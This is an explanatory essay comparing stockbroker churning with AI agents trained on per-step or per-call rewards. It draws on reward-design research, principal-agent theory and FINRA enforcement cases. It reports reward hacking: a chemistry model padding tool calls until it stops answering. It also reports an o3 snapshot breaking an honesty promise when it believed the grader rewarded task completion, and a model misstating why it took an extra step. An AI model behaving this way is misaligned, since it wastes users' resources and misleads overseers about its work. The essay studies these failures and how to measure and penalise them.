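# Churning by AI agents: how reward per action produces needless activity

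## How payment per action produces needless action

Churning means acting on someone's behalf more often than is good for them, because each action earns a payment. The best-known case is the stockbroker who earns a commission on every trade. The broker is paid whether the trade makes or loses money for the client, and so has a reason to keep trading after the useful trades have run out. Securities law uses the word more narrowly, for excessive trading with intent to defraud the customer or reckless disregard for the customer's interests.

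An AI system can face the same incentive. Suppose a company asks a research agent, a program built around a language model, whether a possible supplier has ever gone bankrupt. The agent searches the web, opens some pages, queries a company register and writes an answer. If its developers trained it with a score that went up by one point for every search, or if the vendor bills the company by the search, the twentieth search brings the same reward as the first, even if the third settled the question.

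An AI *agent* is a system that works on a task through a series of actions. Many of these actions are *tool calls*, each a single use of an outside program such as a search engine, a database or a code runner. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, separates the model that chooses the next action from the "harness", the software that runs the tools, keeps the notes and retries whatever fails. The model can choose too many calls, and the harness can add more through automatic retries.

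A *needless action* is one whose expected benefit to the person served is less than what that person gives up for it. A search that finds nothing was not needless if it had a fair chance of finding something, and a trade that made money by luck may still have been needless. *Churning* is needless action that happens because the action itself earns pay or reward.

### Why designers reward steps at all

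In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from scores without being shown the right action. It attempts a task, usually many times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a number, called the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. One common algorithm for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs several attempts at the same task, strengthens the behaviour in those that score above the group's average and weakens the behaviour in those that score below it.

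The simplest approach is an *outcome reward*, which scores the final result, such as whether code passes its tests. This works well for short attempts. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, describes what goes wrong as attempts get longer. Agents now run for ten to more than a hundred turns. In one setup for SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair faults in real software, the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). GRPO applies the final score equally to every turn. If the agent fails because of one bad decision on turn 3, the failure counts equally against that decision and the dozens of good ones that followed. And if every attempt in a group fails, none scores above the group's average, so the algorithm has nothing to strengthen.

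Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and they usually respond by scoring the steps along the way as well as the final result. A *step reward* is given for an intermediate step or a single tool call. It may come from a simple rule or from a *process reward model*, a second model trained to score each step of the agent's work. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists such models among the existing remedies for sparse final rewards. Chen and colleagues found the same approach in every branch of the literature they surveyed. As tasks get longer, a single pass or fail gives researchers less information, so they create denser signals to replace it.

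Step rewards answer a real need, but it is hard to know what a step contributed. Zhang proves that some records can't show even whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof's example, an agent's choice to act or not always matches a hidden coin flip, and its task always succeeds. The record fits a world in which acting guarantees success and holding back would have failed half the time, but it fits the reverse equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. Real logs are rarely that extreme, but of the 42 methods that Zhang's survey examined in full text, 32 had to deal with intermediate steps whose correctness nobody could check directly. Designers in that position tend to reward something they can check, and the easiest thing to check about a tool call is that it took place.

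### A worked example

Suppose the nth action an agent takes for a client is worth 10 − n to the client, so each action is worth a little less than the one before, and each costs the client 2 in fees and waiting time. The first action is worth 9, for a net gain of 7. The seventh has a net gain of 1, the eighth breaks even, and every action from the ninth on leaves the client worse off. The client therefore does best if the agent stops after 7 actions, for a total net gain of 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28.

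Suppose the agent's reward is 1 per action plus a tenth of the gross value. The reward is a training score, so the client doesn't pay it, and we assume that acting costs the agent nothing. The nth action then earns the agent 1 + (10 − n)/10, or 2 − n/10. The nineteenth action still earns 0.1 and the twentieth would earn nothing, so the agent stops after 19. Every action after the tenth harms the client, for example by trading a good holding for a worse one or adding misleading material to a search. This harm cancels the early gains, so the total gross value is zero. After bearing a cost of 2 for each of the 19 actions, the client is 38 worse off.

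| What the agent earns | Pay for the nth action | Agent stops after | Client's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per action plus a tenth of gross value | 2 − n/10 | 19 | −38 |
| A tenth of gross value | 1 − n/10 | 9 | +27 |
| A tenth of value net of cost | (8 − n)/10 | 7 | +28 |

The agent receives a flat payment *b* per action plus a share *s* of gross value. The next action is worth *v* to the client and costs the client *c*. The agent's marginal pay, meaning its pay for one more action, is therefore *b* + *sv*. The agent acts whenever this is above zero, but the client wants it to act only when *v* is above *c*. The agent therefore takes needless actions when *v* is below *c* but above −*b*/*s*. In the example, these are the ninth to the nineteenth actions, each worth less than 2 but more than −10.

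A bigger share of the gross value helps, up to a point. If the flat payment stays at 1 but the share rises from a tenth to half, the agent stops after 11 actions and the client nets 22. But no share of gross value will make the agent stop after 7, because its calculation leaves out the client's cost.

In the table, that omission costs the client only one point out of 28 when the agent earns only on gross value, because each action costs the client just 2. If the cost per action rises to 6, the best stopping point falls to 3 actions, for a net gain of 6. The agent paid a tenth of gross value still continues to 9 actions, and the client loses 9. Dropping the payment per action therefore removes the push towards endless activity but gives the agent no reason to economise.

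The example simplifies by assuming that the value of each further action falls smoothly and that everyone knows what the next one is worth. In a real search, the fortieth query may be the one that finds the document.

### Hidden actions and measurable tasks

A client who knew the value of each action could order the agent to stop after seven. Economists have long studied why clients can't. They call the person served the principal and the person who acts the agent (here a human), and the classic treatment is Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). The agent chooses an action in private, and the principal sees only the result, which also depends on luck. If the principal could see the action too, a contract that penalised the wrong one would be enough. Otherwise pay has to depend on results, and a cautious agent demands compensation for the risk. In Holmström's numerical example,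 a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. The best contract based on running time alone produces half the effort that the owner would get by observing effort directly.

Holmström also proved that any further information about the action, however imperfect, can leave both sides better off. This is the theoretical case for monitoring, and it carries over to AI agents. Other parts of his model apply less directly. The agent in it is tempted to do too little of something nobody sees, whereas churning consists of too many actions, all of which can be counted. The log records every tool call but doesn't show whether the call was worth making. Risk is also mostly irrelevant, because Holmström notes that moral hazard can be avoided when the agent is indifferent to risk, and developers don't need to compensate an AI model in training for bad luck.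 Developers who still add step rewards do so because a model learns slowly from a single noisy score.

The closer match is Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which deals with jobs that have several parts, only some of them measurable. If a school pays teachers by test scores, critics of such schemes argue, the teachers will neglect curiosity and writing for whatever the test covers. Piece rates in a factory can raise the volume of output at the expense of quality. (In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, described his career as a move away from models focused narrowly on pay for performance and towards problems of this kind.)

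The paper's first formal result concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which can be measured, and things that can't, such as courtesy and care over details. The job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. If the contract includes a bonus for punctuality, only time spent on punctuality raises the contractor's pay, so the contractor spends none on the details. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

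An AI agent's calls are easy to count, but their usefulness is hard to measure, so a point per call works like the bonus for punctuality. The proposed cure is harder to apply to agents, because the proof assumes that people will happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide their time within that amount as the client prefers. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of this willingness. A training algorithm can't learn from a reward that never varies, so a developer who stops rewarding steps has to train on some other signal. Holmström and Milgrom do mention that manufacturers who keep piece rates often monitor the quality of the work closely.

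### Reward shapes the agent, price shapes the firm

A broker's commission is both the price the customer pays and the broker's motive to trade. With an AI agent, the price and the motive are separate, but discussions of the subject often treat them as one.

Reward changes the agent only during training, and the agent doesn't accumulate it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that the trained agent will not, in general, care about reward as such. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time an agent puts trash in a can. Training builds up routines for spotting and grabbing trash, but has no particular tendency to build a desire for the button. On this account, an agent that earned a point per search leaves training with a habit of searching, and the habit persists when the agent works for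 customers, where nobody awards points. Saying that an agent "stops after 19" then describes the behavior that training pushes it toward, whether or not the agent does the calculation itself.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and finishing its task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. An early snapshot did so 40%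 and 24% of the time. More capability training had therefore made the model's behavior depend much more on what the documents said the grader rewards.

Turner's essay allows that reward *can* become what an agent aims at; the dispute is over how readily that happens. The answer affects how to test for churning. An agent that searches out of habit would do so everywhere, and a test on any ordinary task would reveal it. An agent that acts on beliefs about its grader might search heavily where it believes searches are rewarded and sparingly elsewhere, so an ordinary test could miss it. This is a conjecture, since Højmark and colleagues studied coding style and honesty and did not count tool calls.

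The customer's price, by contrast, affects the firm's incentives. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, examine the usual arrangement in which a provider charges by the token. The provider sees how the model generated its answer, but the customer sees only the answer and the bill. Since the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, a provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model had produced it as one. Artola Velasco and colleagues identify this as moral hazard in Holmström's sense. The provider can overcharge by misreporting the token count, without any change in the model's behavior.

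A price changes what an agent does only if the firm passes it on through the reward it trains with, the instructions it writes, or the limit it sets on calls, and the firm may not do so. A firm could train its agent with a point per search and then sell the service for a flat monthly fee. It would then pay for the surplus searches itself and have good reason to train them away. Another firm could train on results alone and bill by the call. Its agent would never have been rewarded for an extra call, but the firm would have little reason to remove any that remain.

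### Needless action that nobody pays for

Agents also do a great deal of needless work for reasons unconnected with payment per action. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave a range of language models school arithmetic problems, first without tools and then with the option of using them. They classed a problem as simple for a model if it got the answer right in at least half of eight attempts without tools. On those simple problems GPT-5.2 made 0.10 tool calls per question, Gemini 3 made 0.86, and ReTool-32B, a model whose developers had trained it to use tools, made 3.09. The calls often did harm: Gemini 3's accuracy on its simple problems fell from 98% to 86% once it had tools. (Some of that fall may be a selection effect, because Zeng and colleagues picked the simple problems by the scores without tools.)

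One cause they identify is that models misjudge their own knowledge. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per question on problems that it solved unaided more than 90% of the time. Another cause is training that rewards only a correct answer, with no penalty for the calls made along the way. The number of turns with tool calls rose by as much as 65% during such training. These extra calls correspond to the ninth action in the worked example, which an agent paid a share of gross value takes because nobody has told it what actions cost. The reward permits this waste but doesn't increase with it, so it falls outside the definition of churning.

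Models seem to make needless tool calls when calls carry no penalty, even before any such training. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted 1,482 calls by Llama-3.3-70B on 750 easy tasks, about two per task, though the model could have done these tasks directly. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls on both the easy tasks and the hard ones, where the model needed them.

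Some needless activity looks like caution. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a model a simulated task of opening a door. A register listed which key currently worked. The model could inspect a key first, but according to the instructions, an inspection would only repeat the register and the model was free to open the door at once. Checking earned nothing, yet the model inspected the key first in 14 of 48 sessions, including three in which it had already named the right key in its reply. Inspections fell to 0 of 48 when Yin put a short, irrelevant exchange before the same task. In that exchange, the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant acknowledged it. The door opened in every session, with or without the exchange.

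The order of the tools in the menu, and not just prudence, may explain those 14 inspections. The model checked in 9 of 12 sessions when inspection was listed first, but in only 1 of 12 when opening was. When Yin asked in a follow-up why it had checked, the model cited caution and never mentioned the menu. Yin tested a single model on a toy task, so the rates shouldn't be taken as typical, but the experiment shows that an agent's own account is poor evidence of why it took an extra step.

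The form of the waste doesn't reveal its cause either. *CARE-PO* (2026) sorts redundant calls into irrelevant exploration, continued checking of a settled fact, splitting one query into several, blind retries that repeat an earlier call, and loops that can run until the agent hits its limit. A reward per call could produce any of these, but so could confusion in a model that was never rewarded for making calls. To tell the two causes apart, a developer has to train the same model on the same tasks, removing only the reward per search, and count how many searches disappear, since those were churning.

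## Churning by stockbrokers and the case for policing activity

American regulators let stockbrokers earn a commission on every trade, but the regulators police the trading. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit overseen by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates US brokerage firms. It expects each firm to watch how heavily its brokers trade customers' accounts and to investigate the accounts that stand out. If a firm doesn't, FINRA can fine or expel it, and can bar the brokers from the industry for life.

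There is a good case for policing trades rather than banning pay per trade. A customer who buys a few stocks and keeps them for ten years may pay much less in commissions than in yearly fees, and a ban would take that option away. Policing also requires less knowledge than the client needed in the earlier worked example. That client could stop the agent at the right moment only by knowing what each further action was worth, whereas a regulator can add up what the trades cost without knowing what the next one is worth. If an account has to earn 60% a year to cover those costs, the regulator can tell that the trading isn't for the owner's benefit without judging any particular stock.

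### Control, excess and intent

Churning is a form of securities fraud that US courts split into three elements. In *Mihara v. Dean Witter* (1980), a leading case, a federal appeals court required the customer to show that the broker controlled the trading in the account, that the trading was excessive given the customer's objectives, and that the broker intended to defraud the customer or recklessly disregarded the customer's interests. The National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's appeals body, applied the same elements in *Department of Enforcement vs. Michael Venturino* (2026) to a broker who worked at Aegis Capital from 2014 to 2017.

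Control is easy to show when a customer has signed over the right to trade. Venturino's customers had not, so the council asked whether he controlled their accounts in practice. The customers accepted nearly everything he proposed, and the co-owner of a family glass business testified to relying on him "100 percent". FINRA's investigators compared the trading records with Venturino's office phone log and found 174 trades with no call between him and the customer on the day of the trade or the day before. The council added that the customers couldn't have judged his proposals, because he hadn't told them what the trades cost or how far a stock had to rise to cover that cost.

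Nobody can observe intent directly, so the council inferred Venturino's from financial evidence. Aegis paid him no salary but gave him 75% of the commissions and similar charges on his trades, which came to $144,357 from six accounts. Following earlier SEC decisions, the council reasoned that when a broker's pay and the account's costs are both high enough, the main purpose of the trading must have been to generate commissions, and the broker must have known it. It also counted Venturino's $420,000 in unpaid taxes as a motive. Payment per trade therefore gives a broker a reason to churn and also helps prove that he did so intentionally.

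Regulators can also bring a lesser charge, excessive trading, which doesn't require proof of fraud. FINRA used to have to prove for this charge that the broker controlled the account, but Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since June 30, 2020, removed that requirement for retail customers. A broker must now have a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades, taken together, is not excessive and is in the customer's best interest. FINRA dropped the control requirement from its own rule at the same time, and that rule still covers customers the SEC rule doesn't, such as companies. A churning charge still requires all three elements.

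The change matters because trading can be excessive even when the customer approves every trade. In FINRA's first case under the new rule, settled in October 2022, the broker Charles Malico recommended more than 350 trades in about 17 months to a tax preparer with an account of about $30,000. The trades cost $54,000. Susan Schroeder, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said in InvestmentNews' *Finra slaps $5,000 fine on ex-broker in first Reg BI enforcement action* (2022) that the old rule would have required proof of control and the customer's cooperation. Under the new rule, FINRA needs to show only that the broker's recommendations led to an unusually high level of trading.

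### Turnover and cost-to-equity

Two ratios are the main measures of excessive trading. The *turnover rate* is the total value of an account's purchases over a year divided by its average equity (its value minus any loan). It is the number of times the broker replaced the whole portfolio that year. The *cost-to-equity ratio* is the year's commissions and other trading costs divided by the same average equity. It is the return the account needs to break even.

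A broker might buy $1.2 million of stock over a year for an account with average equity of $100,000, incurring total costs of $24,000.

- Turnover: $1,200,000 ÷ $100,000 = 12
- Cost-to-equity: $24,000 ÷ $100,000 = 24%

The broker has replaced the portfolio once a month on average, and the customer loses money unless the stocks return more than 24% a year. Turnover measures how active the broker is, and the cost-to-equity ratio measures what that activity costs the customer. The cost-to-equity ratio equals turnover times the cost of each dollar of purchases, including the cost of selling the stock later. That cost is 2 cents here, so the ratio is 12 × 2% = 24%. At a tenth of a cent, the same turnover would produce a ratio of only 1.2%.

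Borrowing raises both turnover and costs. A customer with $100,000 of equity who borrows another $100,000 *on margin*, meaning against the stocks in the account, has twice as much stock to trade. Replacing the whole portfolio once then adds 2 to turnover instead of 1 and doubles the commissions, and the customer also pays interest on the loan.

FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026), which closed its case against the New York firm Reid & Rudiger, gives figures for each account. One customer, born in 1944, had average equity of $14,228 and paid $18,523 in trading costs over 14 calendar months. Those costs equaled 130% of the equity, or 112% a year. The stocks rose slightly overall, but after costs the customer lost $16,350.

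The usual warning levels, a turnover of 6 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 20%, come from decided cases. FINRA's rule gives no number and states that no single test defines excessive activity. The appeals court in *Mihara* observed in 1980 that courts and commentators had suggested 6 as a mark of excessive trading. FINRA's appeals council treats a figure above either level as compelling evidence of excess, citing the SEC's 2023 decision against the broker Edward Beyn. The 20% level makes sense as a rule of thumb because US stocks have returned roughly 10% a year over the long run, so an account that pays 20% in costs has to earn about twice the market's usual return to break even.

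These levels are better treated as signs of possible churning than as proof. Customers who enjoy trading and choose their own stocks at a cheap online broker may replace their portfolios every week without any broker pushing them to. A customer who withdraws most of an account's money partway through the year lowers the average equity, which raises both ratios even if the trading stays the same. A broker can also serve a customer badly while the account stays below the levels, if the customer wanted to hold a few safe investments and never trade.

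The Reid & Rudiger order supports this. All 20 accounts were above both warning levels, but FINRA found churning in only eight. One of the other 12 had a turnover of 16 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 102%, higher on both measures than most of the eight. FINRA's complaint against another New York firm, Spartan Capital Securities, includes accounts with turnover as low as 5 and cost-to-equity ratios as low as about 16%, both below the warning levels.

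A customer's agreement to take risks doesn't excuse high ratios, because it isn't an agreement to costs that rule out a profit. Most of Venturino's customers had signed forms giving their objective as "speculation" and their tolerance as "maximum risk". The council replied that the *number* of trades must also suit the customer, and that the ratios can be high enough to show that the trading was unsuitable even for a speculator.

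### The cases and their status

Some of the cases rest on findings after a hearing, some on settlements, and some so far only on allegations. The case against Venturino went through a full hearing and an appeal. In the six accounts for which the hearing panel found against him, turnover ranged from 8 to 55, cost-to-equity ranged from 35% to 165%, and the customers lost $412,775. In April 2026 the council upheld two lifetime bars and ordered him to give up the $144,357 he had earned.

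One of those six accounts shows why losses alone are a poor test. This retirement account lost $8,923 after $28,697 in trading costs, so the stocks Venturino picked had made a profit of nearly $20,000 before costs.

The firm and four individuals settled the Reid & Rudiger case in June 2026, accepting FINRA's findings without admitting or denying them. From 2018 to 2023 the firm's brokers Edward Rudiger and Clifford Reid had customers buy large positions in well-known companies, sell them after a month or two, and buy others. They charged 2% to 4% on each purchase and again on each sale, so replacing a portfolio once cost 4% to 8% of its value. Six replacements a year, the warning level, would have cost 24% to 48%. The 20 customers paid nearly $2.2 million in costs, including almost $2 million in commissions, and lost more than $2.7 million.

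The firm also added a $99 "service charge" to nearly every trade, and at least two customers thought this was the whole commission. In 2015 the SEC had told the firm that the charge, then called a handling fee, appeared excessive and was largely another form of commission, but the firm kept the charge and renamed it.

The two brokers drew on the same research, but their customers lost money for different reasons. Rudiger's 15 customers paid $2.05 million in costs and lost $2.00 million, so their stocks roughly broke even and the costs account for the loss. Reid's five customers paid $150,000 in costs and lost $703,000, mostly because their stocks fell. A regulator who looked only at losses would have blamed overtrading for the losses of Reid's customers, who would have lost most of that money even if trading had been free.

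According to Financial Planning's *Less-common commissions still a temptation for excessive trading, FINRA case shows*, FINRA found turnover of 6 to 57 and ratios of 21% to 96% in 25 accounts at Joseph Stone Capital, on Long Island. It ordered the firm and eight current or former brokers to repay customers about $1.04 million, the full amount of the commissions, fees and margin interest. Three of the brokers agreed to short suspensions.

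FINRA's accusations against Spartan, made in a December 2025 complaint, are larger but not yet proven. According to FX News Group's *FINRA files complaint against Spartan Capital Securities*, FINRA alleges that Spartan earned more than $46 million between January 2018 and April 2022 from over 1,200 accounts with cost-to-equity ratios above 20%. That was about two-thirds of its trading revenue and a third of its total revenue. The 20% ratio is a warning level, and FINRA doesn't claim that all of the $46 million came from churning. The charges cover 114 accounts, and FINRA alleges churning in 35 of them.

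FINRA's *Order Denying Respondents Stapleton's and Darvish's Motions to Sever* (2026) records that all the respondents denied the charges. One of them, the branch manager Frederick Cammarano, settled in April 2026, agreeing to a $15,000 fine and an 18-month suspension from supervisory roles, according to FX News Group's *FINRA suspends, fines former Spartan Capital Securities' branch manager*. The others face a hearing due to begin in January 2027. In a separate proceeding, FINRA designated Spartan a "restricted firm" and demanded that it set aside up to $1,851,000. A hearing officer sent that decision back for further consideration in July (FINRA, *Expedited Decision*, 2026).

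FINRA also filed a complaint in January 2026 against Sutter Securities, a San Francisco firm. It alleges that a broker there made 2,217 trades in 17 months for one 89-year-old client, who paid more than $2.9 million in costs. The broker claimed to be copying an outside fund manager who traded rarely, but FINRA alleges that he traded far more often than the manager and bought back into companies the manager had already sold (InvestmentNews, *FINRA complaint slams California firm for 'ruinous' trading in senior client's account*, 2026).

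| Case | Status | Accounts | Turnover | Cost-to-equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venturino | Found after a hearing; upheld on appeal, April 2026 | 6 | 8 to 55 | 35% to 165% |
| Reid & Rudiger | Settled without admission, June 2026 | 20 | 7 to 17 | 35% to 112% |
| Joseph Stone | Restitution ordered | 25 | 6 to 57 | 21% to 96% |
| Spartan | Alleged; hearing set for January 2027 | 114 | 5 to 184 | 16% to 491% |
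| Sutter | Alleged, January 2026 | 2 | up to 16 | up to 52% |

### Why policing came late

On March 2, 2018, FINRA's examiners sent Reid & Rudiger a report that listed 15 accounts above both warning levels. Rudiger was the broker for at least seven of them. FINRA did not file its complaint until March 2, 2026, eight years later. In the meantime Rudiger kept trading the seven accounts, which paid about $905,000 in costs over the period that the order covers. The ratios had identified the right accounts at the start, but nobody acted in time to stop the trading.

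Venturino's case was also slow. It grew out of an examination in 2016, while he was still trading, but FINRA didn't file its complaint until 2022, and his appeal ended in 2026, nine years after the last of the trades. FINRA alleges that the same accounts and brokers appeared month after month on Spartan's own reports of unusually active accounts, and that the firm took no meaningful action.

Firms are supposed to catch excessive trading long before a regulator does, but the people responsible for this often profit from the trading. Reid & Rudiger's supervisor, Marc Harrison, owned about 98% of the firm through a holding company and also supplied the research behind the trades. The compliance officer, Kelli Mezzatesta, reported to Rudiger. Neither Harrison nor Mezzatesta calculated turnover rates or cost-to-equity ratios, although the company that processed the firm's trades offered reports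 with both. In nearly six years, Mezzatesta never selected an account for investigation. According to the complaint against Sutter, the firm's supervisor was its chief executive and a part owner.

When a customer sold one stock to buy another, Harrison did check that the commissions on the two trades together didn't exceed 5%. Aegis set Venturino a similar limit. But a cap on each trade doesn't limit the total if nobody counts the trades. An account that turns over 12 times a year at 5% each time pays 60% of its equity in commissions, even though every trade passes the check. Anyone who supervises an agent's work one action at a time could make the same mistake.

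Supervisors at Joseph Stone noticed some of the problem accounts. In some they cut the commission on each trade but did not limit the number of trades, so a broker could make up the difference by trading more. In one account whose ratio had reached 20% within six months, the firm stopped paying commissions on sales at a loss but kept paying them on sales at a profit. Such a rule gives brokers a new reason to sell any stock that has gone up. The customer paid more than $70,000 in commissions over nearly three years.

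Customers cannot easily do the checking themselves. Aegis's trade confirmations showed its markup, the amount it added to a stock's price, only per share. To find out how much they had paid in markups, customers would have had to multiply that figure by the number of shares in each trade and add up the results. One customer, who had kept the confirmations in a folder, later called the total "shocking".

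### What it takes to prove churning

FINRA accused Venturino of churning the accounts of 11 customers. Five of them testified at a five-day hearing, and the panel found against him on only four of the 11. It judged the evidence insufficient for the other seven, six of whom had not testified. That doesn't mean Venturino treated those seven fairly. A charge that depends on control needs evidence of how much the customer relied on the broker, and the customer is usually the best witness to that.

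The Spartan hearing will be much longer. FINRA's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2026) sets aside 23 weekdays between January 11 and February 26, 2027, for charges that cover fewer than a tenth of the accounts above the 20% level. Two of the brokers asked for separate hearings, but FINRA's chief hearing officer refused, partly because customers would have had to testify more than once and might have become less willing to testify.

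Regulation Best Interest should make cases like these cheaper to bring, because more of the proof can come from the numbers. But the penalties for the lesser charge can be light. Malico was suspended for six months and fined $5,000, less than a tenth of what his customer had paid in trading costs.

The size of the penalty matters because most wrongdoers may escape it. Suppose a firm gains *G* from churning, regulators catch it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. Churning pays whenever *pF* is less than *G*. If regulators catch one firm in four, making firms return the money isn't enough to deter them, and the penalty has to be at least four times the gain. A lifetime bar may cost a broker in mid-career that much, but it costs less for one who is close to retirement or whose firm is already failing.

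By this standard the Reid & Rudiger penalties were uneven. FINRA barred the two brokers, each with about three decades in the business, for life. It suspended Harrison and Mezzatesta from supervisory roles for three months and fined them $5,000 each. It ordered no restitution to customers because it had expelled the firm and barred the brokers. The firm had already lost its registration for failing to pay its fees.

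None of this proves that policing fails, because enforcement records include only the brokers who broke the rules, not those the rules deterred. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026) notes that an outside review of FINRA's enforcement programme in 2026 recommended changes to make it more consistent and efficient, so some of the delay may be fixable. But if FINRA's account of Spartan is right, punishing individuals has limits. The complaint names 36 other brokers at the firm who traded excessively, and FINRA had already barred or otherwise disciplined all but one of them. The alleged problem involved dozens of brokers, which suggests that it had more to do with how the firm made its money than with any one broker's character.

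### Reverse churning

Most brokerage firms have dealt with churning by moving away from commissions. Jon Henschen, an industry figure whom Financial Planning interviewed about the Joseph Stone case, calls commission-based firms "the exception and not the rule". Firms usually charge a yearly percentage of the customer's assets instead. This fee doesn't depend on how often the adviser trades, so it removes the motive to churn.

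Asset-based fees create a different problem, called *reverse churning*, in which a client pays the fee for an account that the adviser hardly touches. If a client puts $100,000 into a handful of stocks, leaves them alone for ten years, and the account's value stays flat, a fee of 1% a year costs $10,000. A single 2% commission at the start would have cost $2,000. Neither warning level would flag the account, because its turnover is close to zero and its cost-to-equity ratio is 1%. The ratios were designed to detect too much activity, so they can't identify clients who pay ongoing fees for little or no activity.

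In September 2019, three Raymond James companies agreed to pay about $15 million to settle an SEC case of this kind. Two of them had charged advisory fees on accounts that had not traded for at least a year, without doing the account reviews they had promised. The settlement also covered the opposite fault on the commission side of the business, where brokers had recommended that customers sell certain investment trusts early and buy new ones, which cost the customers extra commissions.

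The SEC objected to the missing reviews, not the lack of trading. Leaving an account alone may be the best advice a client can get, and a client might reasonably pay an adviser who reviews the account and decides to do nothing. That adviser's trading record looks the same as the record of one who never reviewed the account, so regulators have to ask what the adviser promised to do and whether the adviser did it.

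### What FINRA says about AI agents

Brokerage firms have started to use AI agents, and the rules on excessive trading apply to the firms whether or not software is involved. FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published on December 9, 2025, is a guide to the risks that it expects firms to manage, and it has a separate section on generative AI (FINRA, 2025). The report was the first in the series to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA also reminded firms in the report that their existing obligations still apply when they use AI.

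FINRA's list of risks includes "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions", which could lead an agent to optimise its decisions in ways that harm investors, firms or markets. A reward for each trade would be a clear example. FINRA also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace, which makes its decisions hard to audit. In a summary for clients, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists monitoring agents among the controls that FINRA wants firms to consider.

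The ratios could easily be applied to an agent that trades customers' accounts, since they depend only on purchases, costs and equity. It is less clear whether similar measures can be applied to a log of searches or other tool calls. The law of churning would be harder to apply to a trading agent. In Venturino's case the council inferred intent from a commission the broker personally received, and an AI agent receives no commission of its own. A regulator would presumably have to show that people at the firm knew what the agent's reward encouraged, or saw the costs rising and let it continue because the firm was collecting the commissions. Excessive trading under Regulation Best Interest would probably be the easier charge, because it depends on whether the firm had a reasonable basis for the whole series of trades it recommended.

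## What AI agents learn when steps or tool calls earn reward

Experiments in chemistry and mathematics, though not in brokerage, support FINRA's concern about poorly designed reward functions. Several research groups have rewarded language models for intermediate steps or tool calls and counted the models' actions. In the worst cases, the models took many more steps, most of them useless, and got worse at the task they were meant to learn.

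### A chemistry model that kept calling tools

The cleanest comparison comes from *One Policy Is Enough*, by Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to answer chemistry questions by calling databases and calculators. One question asks for a compound's identification number in the PubChem database and its molecular weight. The model has to look up the number first because the tool that returns the weight requires it. The questions take two to six calls each, with an average of 3.15.

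Each question comes with a *reference chain*, a checked list of the tool calls it requires. A program can compare the model's calls with that list to calculate *recall*, the share of the required calls that the model made, and *precision*, the share of the model's calls that were on the list.

One training run rewarded only recall, so the model earned credit for each required tool call and lost nothing for any other call. After 100 rounds of GRPO, it made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them used a tool it had already used on that question. In 97% of attempts, it ran out of budget without giving an answer.

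Before training, the model had a precision of 85% and a recall of 86%, counting a call as a match if it used the right tool. The recall reward raised recall to 98% but cut precision to 20%. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 54% to at most 3%, because after training it gave no answer 97% of the time.

(The figure of 18.33 is odd, because Dariani and colleagues give the budget as 16 calls. Their precision and recall scores together imply about 15.7 calls per question, so the higher figure may include calls that the scoring left out. Either way, the model made five or six times as many calls as it needed.)

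The model didn't stop to answer because the program scored only the calls. Writing an answer earned nothing and ended the attempt, while another call carried no penalty and might still match something on the list.

### Scoring a list of calls by hand

To charge for extra calls, Dariani and colleagues switched to *F1*, a standard score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. If the model makes *n* calls, the reference chain has *L*, and *m* of them match, then recall is *m*/*L*, precision is *m*/*n*, and

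F1 = 2*m* / (*n* + *L*).

Suppose a question requires three tool calls: look up a compound's number, get its weight, and calculate how readily it dissolves in fat. One attempt makes those three calls. A padded attempt makes the same three, repeats two of them, and adds three irrelevant ones, such as a patent search. A short attempt makes the first two and stops.

| Attempt | Calls made | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
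|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 8 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Under the recall reward, the padded attempt scores the same as the exact one and higher than the short one. Training then doesn't favor three calls over eight, and a model that can't reliably identify the three it needs scores best by making every available call. Under F1, the padded attempt scores lowest.

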